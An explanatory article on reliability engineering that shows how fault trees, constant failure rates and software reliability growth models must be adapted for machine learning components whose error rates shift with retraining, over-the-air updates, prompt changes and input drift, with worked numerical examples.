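# Failure rates of machine learning components that change with updates and drift

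## Fault trees and the assumption of a constant failure rate

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the component failures that can produce it. According to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle such diagrams, Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 and Boeing developed it into a calculating tool for aerospace. The chemical and nuclear power industries later adopted it, and an international standard, IEC 61025, now defines it. Engineers draw fault trees at the design stage to estimate how often a system will fail, and after accidents to work out how they happened. Both uses require a probability for every component at the bottom of the diagram. Analysts usually get that probability from a failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of use (an hour, a mile, a request), and they usually treat the rate as constant.

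A constant failure rate is a fair simplification for a valve or a relay, but it fits machine learning components less well. Developers train these components, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images or the language model behind a support chat, on data instead of writing out rules. They also retrain them, replace them remotely and reword their instructions, while the inputs change with the seasons and the customers. Any of these changes can move the error rate, so a figure measured in March may be wrong when an accident happens in June.

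### A fault tree for one collision

Suppose a car brakes automatically. A learned detector picks out obstacles in the camera images. A separate backup brake monitor measures the distance to whatever lies ahead and brakes if the detector has missed it. The monitor can fail in two ways: its distance sensor is dead, or its software has hung. With invented probabilities, the tree looks like this:

```
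Vehicle hits obstacle
└─ AND
   ├─ Detector misses obstacle         0.001
   └─ Backup brake monitor fails
      └─ OR
         ├─ Distance sensor is dead    0.006
         └─ Monitor software has hung  0.004
```

The collision at the top of the tree is the top event, and the component failures at the bottom, where the numbers are entered, are the basic events. The monitor's failure is between them, and its probability follows from the two entries below it. Choosing the top event takes some care. In *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data*, Verkuil, Budde and Bucur (2022) derived fault trees from the records of Dutch domestic heaters. They point out that a heater that does not start and one that stops after a short run can have completely different causes, and so need different trees.

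An OR gate passes a failure upward if any of its inputs fails, an AND gate only if all of them do. For two events A and B:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the events are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B). The monitor then fails with probability 0.006 + 0.004 − 0.000024, or about 0.01, and the probability of a collision is about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, for each obstacle in the car's path.

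Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the extreme case, in which B fails whenever A fails and the output of the AND gate is P(A). Suppose the detector misses obstacles only in dense fog, and the same fog always defeats the distance sensor. The collision probability is then one in 1,000, a hundred times the first answer, because the backup does nothing to reduce it.

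In *Fault Tree Handbook*, the manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) ask only for the order of magnitude of the inputs: "Extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)". By that standard, an update that changes a detector's error rate by a tenth hardly matters to the tree, but one that raises it tenfold matters a great deal, because the AND gate then gives a collision probability ten times higher.

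### Failures per hour and failures per demand

The detector's 0.001 is a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a component fails on one randomly chosen request or situation. A pfd does not involve time, whereas a failure rate is always given per unit of use. Vesely and colleagues recommend a rate per hour when the chance of failure grows with exposure (the amount of use over which failures are counted), for instance through corrosion. They recommend a probability per demand when the weakness is inherent in the component and shows up when the component has to operate. The NASA manual's example of a failure per demand is a relief valve that fails to lift when the pressure passes its limit.

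Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that assessors would normally give an image classifier a probability of failure per image and a self-driving car a failure rate per mile or hour. Converting between the two measures requires the frequency of demands. If an obstacle appears in the car's path once every ten hours and the detector misses one in 1,000, the detector produces a miss about once every 10,000 hours. If the car moves to a city where obstacles appear hourly, the failure rate is ten times higher even though the detector is the same.

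The pfd depends on use as well. For a fixed program, Zhao writes it as a sum over all possible demands x:

pfd = Σ (probability that demand x occurs) × (1 if the component fails on x, otherwise 0)

The probabilities in the first bracket make up the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input or situation occurs in use. Two customers with the same software but different profiles have different pfds, so the software has no single true pfd.

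### The flat part of the bathtub

For a component with a constant failure rate λ, the standard formula is

P(failure by time t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

The exponential formula R(t) = exp(−λt) follows from a single assumption, that a working component's chance of failing in the next short interval depends only on the length of the interval and not on the component's age. Let R(t) be the probability that the component still works at time t, and let λ be the constant failure rate. Over a short step Δt, a fraction λΔt of the survivors fails, so R(t + Δt) = R(t)(1 − λΔt). Shrinking the step gives dR/dt = −λR, and the solution that starts at R(0) = 1 is exp(−λt). At a rate of one miss per 10,000 hours, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 hours is 1 − exp(−0.1), about 0.095. Analysts often use λt instead, here 0.1, which overstates the answer by about 5 per cent, and by less when λt is smaller.

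Under this formula, a component that has not yet failed is always as good as new, but real hardware ages. Its failure rate typically follows a bathtub curve, starting high while manufacturing defects come to light, then staying low and flat, then rising as parts wear out. The formula applies to the flat middle period. Stamatelatos and colleagues call the constant rate "the standard assumption" and state that it presupposes no wear-out and a burn-in (a trial run before delivery) that has removed every early failure. Engineers can make this roughly true by running parts in and replacing them before they age. Schäbe (2025) describes both measures in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* and finds that several of the safety standards he checked mention neither.

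A constant-rate model can have the correct mean lifetime and still give the wrong probability of survival at a given time. Vesely and colleagues compare two suppliers whose components both last 100 hours on average. Supplier A's parts fail at a constant rate, while supplier B's wear out, with normally distributed lifetimes and a standard deviation of 40 hours. After 10 hours, 90.5 per cent of A's parts and 98.8 per cent of B's are still working. After 200 hours, the figures are 13.5 per cent for A and 0.62 per cent for B. They restrict the constant-rate model to order-of-magnitude work and refer readers elsewhere if burn-in or wear-out matters.

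### Why software fails at random

Software has no defects that burn-in can expose and no parts that wear out. A frozen, deterministic program gives the same output every time for the same input and internal state, so a given combination of the two either always causes a failure or never does. Failures occur at random times because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random times.

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) models software failures by dividing all possible input histories into a large set that the program handles correctly and a small set that it does not. Inputs arrive at random, so the program occasionally encounters a history from the small set. If there are many faults, each rarely triggered and independent of the others, then by a limit theorem of Grigelionis the failures together approach a Poisson process, in which events occur at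 a constant average rate with exponentially distributed gaps. The same formula describes the flat middle of the bathtub curve, but this derivation does not rely on physical wear.

Schäbe and Braband use the Therac-25 as an illustration, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults had been present from the start but took effect only when an operator typed a particular unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. They very roughly estimate that the machines had delivered 50,000 treatments before the first overdose.

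Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced on average once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2. The number of errors found in testing is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate unless one also knows how often users will encounter them. The same applies to a learned component's benchmark score.

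A trained detector with frozen weights (the numbers set during training) fits the model quite well because it is a fixed function that makes errors on some images. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but Schäbe and Braband say that their model can handle internal randomness the same way as random inputs.

The constant-rate model requires that the process triggering the faults be stationary and that the software stay the same. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) states the same condition for a single fault, whose failure rate holds only while the distribution of inputs is stable. The failure rate can also change when the software does not. *Runtime reliability monitoring for complex fault-tolerance policies* (2022) represents faulty memory handling by a failure rate that rises with every new stimulus until a restart. For ordinary software, *The First 50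 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) shows a failure rate that falls during testing and then, in service, spikes at each change. *Industrial Computing Systems* (2015) likens an upgrade to the start of another burn-in period. Software reliability growth models describe the fall during testing, and calculations with a varying rate need a more general formula than the one above.

### Four ways in which a learned component's rate moves

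After a component is retrained or given new weights, its old failure rate can't be assumed to still apply, even though the new weights aren't necessarily worse. A programmer who fixes a conventional program edits certain lines and can at least argue that the others behave as before, but retraining can change the response to any input, including inputs nobody meant to affect. Reliability engineers were strict about much smaller changes. Schäbe and Braband hold that a component with its bugs fixed usually counts as a different component, and Vesely and colleagues hold that a changed design needs its own analysis.

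An over-the-air update is a software change sent remotely to devices already in use. Worn brake pads fail car by car because the cars differ in age and mileage, so the fleet's failure rate changes slowly. An update can put the same new detector into every car at nearly the same time, causing the fleet's rate to jump. It can also violate the AND gate's assumption that its input events are independent. The 1981 handbook uses the term "common cause failures" for multiple failures produced by a single cause, such as an operator miscalibrating all the sensors. An update package that contains both the detector and the brake monitor's software may belong in this category, because one faulty package could raise the probabilities of both basic events together. Multiplying their separate probabilities would then understate the risk.

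A language model's output depends on its weights, but also on the prompt (the text that instructs the model), the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, the documents that a search tool supplies, the filters, and the software that routes requests to machines. Providers may also quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and customers often cannot tell. Of seven hosting services that *Silent Updates* (2026) examined, only Together AI disclosed quantization for individual deployments. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports what may be a small example of a hidden change. Database code from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper gives the infrastructure as the suspected cause. Since these models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, a single failure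 on the second day is weak evidence of a change.

Drift occurs when a component stays the same while its inputs, or the right answers to them, change over time. A new tax threshold, for example, can make a chatbot's correct reply wrong. A change in the mix of inputs is enough to alter the failure rate of any component that handles some inputs better than others. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. In a hypothetical mix where nine requests in ten resemble the easier test and the rest resemble the harder one, the model would fail on about 13 per cent of requests. If the proportions were reversed, it would fail on about 41 per cent.

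The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 is the classic case from conventional software. Schäbe and Braband recount that its builders reused a navigation unit and its software from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 accelerated harder sideways, which pushed a number out of range and crashed both the main and backup computers. The record of successful flights was accurate, but it came from Ariane 4, which flew a different path.

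Retraining, remote replacement and new settings change the component, whereas drift changes its surroundings. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the component still responds to each kind of input as before, so an analyst with failure counts for each kind can reweight them to the new mix. After the component itself changes, those counts describe a version that is no longer running. Both changes often happen at once, and an analyst can't tell from a rise in errors alone which one caused it. Zhao adds another complication, the procedure for deciding what counts as a failure. Stricter reviewers will raise the measured rate even if neither the component nor its use has changed.

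Usage of the word "drift" varies. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of language models, uses it for two kinds of change to the component. "Version drift" occurs when a provider alters how it delivers a model, and "product drift" occurs when the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind a name.

### What counts as a version

The name of a model is a poor label for failure data because the model behind it can change. Google's cloud service offers a Gemini alias that always points to the latest stable model, and DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for a succession of models. *Silent Updates* documents both cases. A customer who logs a year of failures under one of these names could end up with a failure rate averaged over several models.

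When calculating a failure rate, a version is the full configuration that was running: weights, prompt, settings, tools and serving software. The same weights with two different prompts are two versions. At least those who run the system can record the version exactly. *Silent Updates* describes deployments that have a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the content itself, and remain available for later queries. A customer of a closed service can log the date, prompt and settings, but has to rely on the provider for the rest.

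Under this strict definition, every change of prompt starts a new count at zero, so a component that changes weekly never accumulates much exposure under any one version. A fleet that drives a million miles, divided evenly among twenty versions, has 50,000 miles of evidence for each. Pooling the versions gives a larger sample but assumes that the changes made no difference to the failure rate.

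## How a changing failure rate enters the calculation

An analyst who knows which version ran in each hour of use can keep the exponential formula and change only its exponent, which becomes the sum of each version's rate times its own hours:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − exp(−Σ rate_v × hours_v)

### One rate for each version

Suppose a detector passes through three versions in 1,000 hours of driving, with these invented rates:

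| Version | Hours | Failures per hour | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.0001 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.00002 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.050 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.000116 (average) | 0.116 |

The chance of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−0.116), or about 0.110. The expected counts add because the detector has to survive each version's hours in turn, so the survival probabilities multiply: exp(−0.060) × exp(−0.006) × exp(−0.050) = exp(−0.116). Otani, Christian and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Methods for Cyclical and Coupled Systems with Changing Failure Rates*, derive the same expression for two rates. If the rate changes continuously instead of in steps, the exponent becomes −∫λ(t)dt. For a component with a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the expected count is Σ pfd_v × demands_v, and the same exponential is a good approximation when the pfds are small.

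The average rate of 0.000116 gives the right answer for the 1,000 hours as a whole, but it is a poor guide to any one hour. Version 3's failure rate is 4.3 times the average, and version 2's is 5.8 times lower than the average. Version 3 ran for a tenth of the time but accounts for 43 per cent of the expected failures. The average has to be weighted by hours, because the plain mean of the three rates, 0.000207, would overstate the chance of a failure, putting it at 0.187.

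Changes in the surroundings can enter the sum in the same way. Otani and colleagues model a computer that controls a small nuclear reactor and fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour, or 0.005 after the room's cooling fails. If the cooling fails at hour 200, the chance that the computer fails within 300 hours is 1 − exp(−0.2 − 0.5), about 0.50. Using the lower rate throughout would give 0.26, and the higher rate 0.78.

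Simulations need more care because a failure time drawn in advance can become out of date when the rate changes. This can happen in EMRALD, a risk-assessment program from Idaho National Laboratory, which draws a random failure time for each component and then jumps from event to event. Otani and colleagues offer two remedies. "Adjust" accounts for the component's survival so far and applies the new rate to the remaining time. "Resample" draws a new lifetime, as for a replacement part. They warn against confusing the two. In their example, a component enters peak production about once a day, but its failure rate stays at 0.01 per day. Its mean life over 1,000 runs was 90 days and 23 hours without resampling, but 11 days and 14 hours with resampling at every peak.

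The size of that drop is odd because a component with a constant rate is as good as new at every moment, so replacing the old draw with a fresh one should leave the mean life at about 100 days. If each new draw stayed in force alongside the earlier ones, the effective rate would climb by 0.01 every day and the mean life would be about 12 days, which is close to the reported figure. Whatever caused the drop, any program that handles version histories can be tested by splitting the hours at an update that leaves the rate unchanged and checking that the answer stays the same.

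### When only the mix of inputs changes

When drift affects only the mix of inputs, the analyst can reweight the error probabilities by each kind's new share of use:

pfd = Σ (share of kind k in use) × (error probability on kind k)

Suppose a car's obstacle detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 in ordinary conditions and one in 100 in winter. If winter makes up 20 per cent of its use, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0028. If the owner moves the cars north and winter rises to half of all use, the pfd almost doubles to 0.0055. The owner can calculate this without any further test driving.

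Software engineers worked on this problem long before learned components were common. Wohlin (1995), in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, had telephone exchanges in mind, where operators keep adding services and customers change their habits. Retesting the whole system for every expected change would cost too much, so he proposed recalculating its reliability from records of the original test. The procedure has six steps, and his invented example runs as follows:

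1. Take the requirement from the specification. Here the software must run for 50 time units between failures on average.
2. Before testing, estimate how many faults each part contains. One method is capture-recapture, which infers the number of undiscovered faults from the overlap between different inspectors' lists. The four services in the example contain an estimated 4, 2, 5 and 4 faults.
3. During testing, record where the faults turn up. The testers find and fix 7 of the 15, which leaves 8.
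4. Record how long each service takes to run, here between 1 and 4 time units.
5. Estimate how likely each remaining fault is to cause a failure when its service runs. These probabilities range from 0.01 to 1.
6. Simulate random use under the new profile and note the time between failures.

The software had met the requirement under the old profile, but under the new one the first six gaps between failures ranged from 1 to 30 time units, all well short of 50. Wohlin concludes that the developers would have to find more faults before the change in use took place. He acknowledges that only experience can show whether the procedure predicts what users see.

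A learned detector has no list of faults to locate, but its developers can measure its error rate on labelled images of each kind and recalculate the pfd with the weighted sum above. This approach has the same weakness as Wohlin's method. Testers concentrate on the uses they expect to be common, so they know least about the rare ones, which matter if the profile shifts. Suppose the detector made no errors on 200 images of unlit tunnels. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its error rate there would still be 1.5 per cent. At that rate, tunnels would add 0.00015 to the pfd if they made up 1 per cent of use, but 0.0045 if they made up 30 per cent, which is more than the 0.0028 that the detector had for all conditions together.

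Reweighting fails when a new kind of situation appears, because there is no error probability to weight. Wohlin's procedure assumes that the structure of use stays the same and only the probabilities within it change. Reweighting also fails when the right answers change, as with the new tax threshold, because that changes the error probabilities. Less obviously, it fails when the kinds of situation are defined too broadly. If "winter" covers both light frost and blizzards, a year with more blizzards raises the error probability for winter, and the weighted sum does not include this increase.

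### Why averages mislead under an AND gate

Put the same detector in a tree with the backup brake monitor, and suppose that winter also affects the monitor:

| Conditions | Share of use | Detector fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Winter | 20% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Average | | 0.0028 | 0.028 | 0.000208 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0028 × 0.028 = 0.0000784. The true probability is 0.8 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.000208, which is 2.7 times as high, and the second term, for winter, accounts for 96 per cent of it.

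The two components in this example fail independently within each season, but multiplying their average failure rates understates the risk because both have their bad periods at the same time. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.0001296, exactly the missing amount. It can also be negative, in which case the averages overstate the risk. If the monitor instead failed with probability 0.1 in ordinary conditions and 0.01 in winter, the true figure would be 0.0001, while the averages would give 0.00023. The relative error is much smaller for an OR gate, because averages add correctly and only the small overlap term is wrong.

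Reliability engineers know the error of combining averaged failure probabilities from equipment that is used only in an emergency. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, warn that combining the average probabilities of basic events does not give the average probability of the top event. The top event's probability should be computed over time first and then averaged. For example, suppose two identical safety valves have hidden failures that are found only by a test every T hours. At time t after a test, each valve has failed with a probability of about λt, which averages λT/2 over the interval. Multiplying the two averages gives (λT)²/4 as the probability that both valves have failed, but the average of (λt)² is (λT)²/3, a third higher. The results differ because the valves were last tested on the same day, so their failure probabilities rise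 together even though they fail independently.

Updates create the same pattern. The numbers in the table would be the same if "winter" stood for the fifth of the year in which a faulty package ran on both the detector and the monitor. The remedy is to evaluate the tree separately for each combination of versions and conditions that occurred, then weight each result by that combination's share of use.

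### Staggered rollouts and shared updates

Developers often send an update to a small part of a fleet first. During the rollout the fleet's failure rate is a mixture of the old and new rates, and the expected number of failures is again a sum of rate times hours, now counted in vehicle-hours. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10 hours a week and the developer replaces version 2 of the earlier example (0.00002 per hour) with version 3 (0.0005), in a tenth of the cars in the first week, half in the second and all of them in the third:

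| Week | Hours on version 2 | Hours on version 3 | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 10,000 | 5.00 |

The total is 8.28 expected failures, compared with 15 if all the cars had received version 3 on the first day. The fleet's average rate in the second week is 0.00026 per hour, but no car has that rate, so an analyst studying a particular car needs that car's installation date.

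A staggered rollout limits the damage further if someone notices the problem and stops the rollout, but the first group may be too small to reveal it. Version 3 fails 25 times as often as version 2, but there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 100 cars that receive it in the first week will have a failure that week.

Once the rollout is complete, every car has the same detector, which affects the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. Suppose each update has a 10 per cent chance of performing like version 3 and otherwise performs like version 2. The expected number of failures is 0.68 a week. If each car's quality were drawn separately, as with parts from a mixed batch, the probability of five or more failures in a week would be about 0.07 per cent. With one update for the whole fleet, all the cars have either the good rate or the bad one, so the probability rises to about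 5.6 per cent.

The closest equivalent in conventional reliability work is the common-cause factor, usually written β. Brissaud and Oliveira define it as the probability that a failure in one channel also occurs in all the other working channels, and their examples use values between 0.02 and 0.10. Even small values matter. Two channels that each fail with probability 0.01 fail together with probability 0.0001 if they are independent, but about 0.0006 if 5 per cent of each channel's failures are common to both.

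Unlike a common-cause failure, which disables the channels at the same moment, a bad update raises the failure rate of every car, and the cars then usually fail on different days and different roads. Two cameras in one car that run the same detector and look at the same obstacle come much closer to a conventional common-cause failure. A β estimated from valves or sensors does not obviously apply to either situation.

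### Fault trees that accept a varying rate

Conventional analysis ignores time and treats a system failure as a fixed consequence of component failures. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* (2015) argues that these static assumptions often make an analysis feasible at all, and that they work well if time dependencies and interactions between components are weak. An ordinary fault tree can still include a varying failure rate if the analyst recalculates its basic events for each date. The software that Brissaud and Oliveira used already does this for parts that wear out or undergo periodic tests.

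Dynamic fault trees add gates that represent the order of events. Grimstad and Morozov (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, list three of them. A PAND gate passes on a failure only if its inputs fail in a set order, an FDEP gate makes dependent components fail when a trigger event occurs, and a SPARE gate switches on a backup when the main unit fails. A backup can be dormant, active or failed, and a dormancy factor lowers its failure rate while it waits, so the calculation uses two rates. If a spare has an active rate of 0.001 per hour and a dormancy factor of 0.1, and it waits for 500 hours and then runs for 100, the exponent in its failure probability is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.

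Analysts usually solve these trees by turning them into a Markov chain, a model that jumps between states (main unit working, spare running, both failed) at constant rates. The rates can differ from state to state but do not depend on calendar time, so the chain cannot represent a rate that changes on the date of an update. At least two methods can handle such a change. Brissaud and Oliveira describe multi-phase Markov models, which use a separate chain for each phase of fixed length and carry the probabilities over from one phase to the next. They use the phases for periodic tests, but an update could also start a new phase. The other method is simulation. *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2016) describes a version that accepts any distribution of failure times for components that are not repaired. It samples failures more often than they would occur and then corrects for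 this, so that very rare top events still appear in the runs. The three-version example defines such a distribution, so this method should work for it.

The choice of method probably matters less than the failure rates used in it. Brissaud and Oliveira analyzed the same safety systems with fault trees, Markov models, a simulation technique and simple approximate equations, and got very similar results from all four.

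Fault maintenance trees model wear and repair. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking of Smart Building Maintenance using Fault Maintenance Trees* (Cauchi, Hoque and colleagues, 2018) applies them to a building's heating and ventilation system. Each basic event degrades through several levels before it fails. A special gate speeds up the degradation of some components when another one fails. An inspection module checks the components at fixed intervals and triggers a repair module, which either cleans a part, moving it back one level, or replaces it, returning it to new.

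For a learned component, ageing training data can be treated as degradation in this way, but retraining differs from replacement. A new fan of the same type starts with the failure rate that the old fan had when it was new, whereas retraining may leave a detector with a higher rate than before. The analyst would have to give each retrained version its own failure rate, which the standard repair module does not do.

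Other researchers re-evaluate the tree while the system is running. *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) adds a layer of observable symptoms below the basic events of a drone's fault tree, and a program on board reads the processor temperature and battery level every second. The program converts the temperature into a failure rate with the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a process to temperature. With the paper's constants, the processor's mean time to failure falls from 1,000 hours at 29 °C to about 340 hours at 60 °C. The battery has its own Markov model, whose starting state depends on the battery's charge at that moment. In one test, the researchers simulated a sudden drop in charge from 80 to 40 per cent after 250 seconds and an overheating processor after 400 seconds. At 500 seconds, the calculated failure probability passed 0.9, the limit at which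 the drone was to make an emergency landing.

Engineers can also use live data to correct the fault tree itself. *Safety + AI* (Gheraibia, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) describes a program trained on a system's normal behaviour. When something abnormal happens, the program checks whether the fault tree explains it, and may recommend repairing the tree if it does not. This method addresses missing causes and wrong gates, but it does not address outdated failure rates.

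None of these works gives a learned component a failure rate that changes from one version to the next. Aslansefat and colleagues left the drone's object detector for future work. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project on search-and-rescue drones that does monitor the software that finds people in camera images. This monitoring is separate from the fault tree, which covers the battery, processor and rotors. SafeML measures how much recent camera images differ from the training images, and DeepKnowledge examines the activity inside the network. When the combined uncertainty exceeded 90 per cent at high altitude, the drone flew lower to get a better view. A separate set of rules combines these results with the fault tree's output to determine whether the mission continues.

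Such a monitor can warn of drift, but it measures how unfamiliar the input is, not how likely the component is to fail, so analysts cannot enter its output directly into a basic event. SafeML's measure would also miss some updates. Because it compares images with images, it would not change if developers retrained the detector on the same pictures with different settings, even if the new version made ten times as many errors.

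## Software reliability growth models

Reliability engineers have worked with changing failure rates in software since the early 1970s. Software reliability growth models describe how the rate falls as testers run a program until it fails, a programmer repairs the fault, and testing resumes. The models use the times between failures to estimate the current rate and forecast later ones. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, considers variable rates inevitable because developers keep modifying software throughout its life. He adds that a bad modification or an abrupt change in use can make software less reliable, but most growth models describe only improvement.

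### Five models of a falling rate

One of the oldest models comes from Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*. It assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each one causes failures at the same rate φ, and that every repair removes exactly one fault. The failure rate before failure number i is then

φ × (N − i + 1)

With 100 faults and φ = 0.01 per hour, the program starts at one failure per hour. The rate falls to 0.5 before the 51st failure and 0.01 before the last. *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* describes the model as extremely simple and its conclusions as having only limited applicability. Fitting the model can also fail. *Software models*, a study of how to estimate N and φ, reports that the best-fitting number of faults is sometimes infinite. This happens when the gaps between failures do not lengthen during testing.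 The data then show no improvement, and the model can reproduce a constant failure rate only with infinitely many faults, each adding almost nothing to the rate.

Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979 treats the failures as a Poisson process whose rate declines smoothly:

expected failures by time t = a(1 − exp(−bt))

failure rate at time t = ab exp(−bt)

Here a is the number of failures that unlimited testing would reveal, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. The number of remaining faults decays exponentially, like the number of surviving components in the constant-rate model. With a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour, the failure rate starts at one per hour and falls to exp(−1), or about 0.37 per hour, after 100 hours. By then the testers have found about 63 faults, and about 37 remain. If the developers then release the program and stop repairing it, the failure rate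 stays at 0.37 per hour as long as the program's use does not change.

In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) apply the same curve to a system that failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time. They estimate that it would fail about 105 times in all, so about seven failures remain. Even after 98 failures, the current rate is considerably uncertain. Their best estimate is 0.85 failures per hour, but they can be 95 per cent certain only that it does not exceed 1.47.

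Software reliability growth models measure processor time because a program can fail only while it is running. According to Lyu, all models used calendar time until Musa proposed execution time in 1975, and predictions improved. The equivalent for a machine learning component might be miles driven or calls to the model. If a chatbot's failures per week rise by half while its requests double, its failure rate per request falls by a quarter.

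The first two models give every fault the same rate. The Musa-Okumoto model assumes that some faults cause failures more often than others. Testers tend to find the frequent ones first, so later repairs bring less improvement:

expected failures by time t = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

failure rate at time t = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt)

The initial failure rate is λ₀, and θ determines how much each repair lowers the rate. If θ is 0.017, each repair lowers it by about 1.7 per cent of its current value. The expected number of failures grows logarithmically with time and has no upper limit.

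The power-law model has a different shape again:

expected failures by time t = (t/η)^β

failure rate at time t = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1)

The constant η sets the time scale. The rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1 and rises if β is above 1. With β = 0.5, the rate halves each time the total test time quadruples. Of the four formulas so far, only this one can also describe software that gets steadily worse.

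The choice of model matters most for long forecasts. In the following comparison, the constants give all three curves the same rate at 100 hours:

| Model | Failures expected by 100 h | Rate at 100 h | Rate at 1,000 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 63 | 0.37 | 0.000045 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 58 | 0.37 | 0.055 |
| Power law, β = 0.5 | 74 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The forecasts for 1,000 hours differ by a factor of more than 2,500. The failure counts at 100 hours would hardly distinguish the first two models, because a count with a mean of 63 varies by about 8 in either direction by chance. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) advise against trusting any single model in advance. Analysts can apply several models to the same program, check how well each predicted later failures, and gradually learn which to trust. That check covers only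 the range of failure rates the program has already reached.

Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model allows for repairs that increase the failure rate. It treats the failure rate after each repair as a random draw from a gamma distribution, whose mean usually falls from one repair to the next. Suppose the mean halves from 0.02 to 0.01 per hour and the distribution's shape parameter, which controls how widely the rates scatter, is 2. The chance that the new rate is higher than the old one is then 7/27, or about 26 per cent.

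### Testing the assumptions on learned components

The Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models assume a fixed number of faults, but faults are hard to identify in a machine learning component. When a detector misses a cyclist at dusk, testers cannot trace the miss to a faulty line of code, and the weights that produced it also produce thousands of correct detections. Testers can count the images that the detector gets wrong, but the count depends on how many images they use. Some errors may also be impossible to remove. If two scenes look identical to the camera and only one contains an obstacle, retraining will not let the detector tell them apart.

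For this reason, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubt that the reliability of an AI system approaches 1 as testing continues. They point to a remedy that Bastani and Chen proposed in 1990, which adds a second Poisson process with a fixed rate to the declining one. In the Goel-Okumoto example, a fixed rate of 0.05 per hour gives

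failure rate at time t = exp(−0.01t) + 0.05

At 1,000 hours the failure rate is 0.05, about a thousand times the original forecast of 0.000045. The difference is hard to see in the first 100 hours, when testers would expect 68 failures instead of 63.

The models also assume that a repair removes one fault and changes nothing else, which is not true of retraining. Suppose a detector misses 1,000 obstacles in a large set of test images, and retraining corrects 300 of these misses but introduces 200 new ones. The total falls to 900, which looks like modest reliability growth, but more than a fifth of the remaining misses are new and occur in situations that the previous version handled correctly. A growth model that assumes a fixed number of faults would count all 900 as left over from the original 1,000.

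The difference can matter a great deal in a fault tree. In the earlier example, winter affects both the detector and the backup brake monitor. Retraining might lower the detector's probability of missing an obstacle from 0.001 to 0.0001 in ordinary conditions but raise it from 0.01 to 0.012 in winter. The detector's overall pfd would then fall by 11 per cent, from 0.0028 to 0.00248, but the collision probability would rise by 16 per cent, from 0.000208 to 0.000241, because the monitor is also weakest in winter.

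Ordinary repairs can introduce faults too. Littlewood and Strigini note that most growth models either assume perfect repairs or average out short-term drops in reliability, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. They report that the reliability of some large systems levels off after many repairs, when the next repair is as likely to harm as to help. A learned component may well reach this point earlier, because every retraining could degrade any of its behaviour.

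Some changes to an AI product resemble conventional repairs. If a support chatbot keeps giving wrong answers about tax, its operator can add a rule that sends every tax question to a human. As long as the rule recognizes tax questions correctly, it removes one kind of failure and leaves the answers to other questions unchanged. Rewording the chatbot's prompt might not fix the tax answers, and it might change the others.

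Of the five models, Littlewood and Verrall's comes closest to describing retraining, because it draws a new failure rate from a distribution instead of subtracting one fault's contribution from the old rate. If the analyst chooses the usual declining mean, the model still assumes steady improvement on average. Drawing each rate independently also probably understates the continuity between versions, since a retrained detector usually handles most images as its predecessor did.

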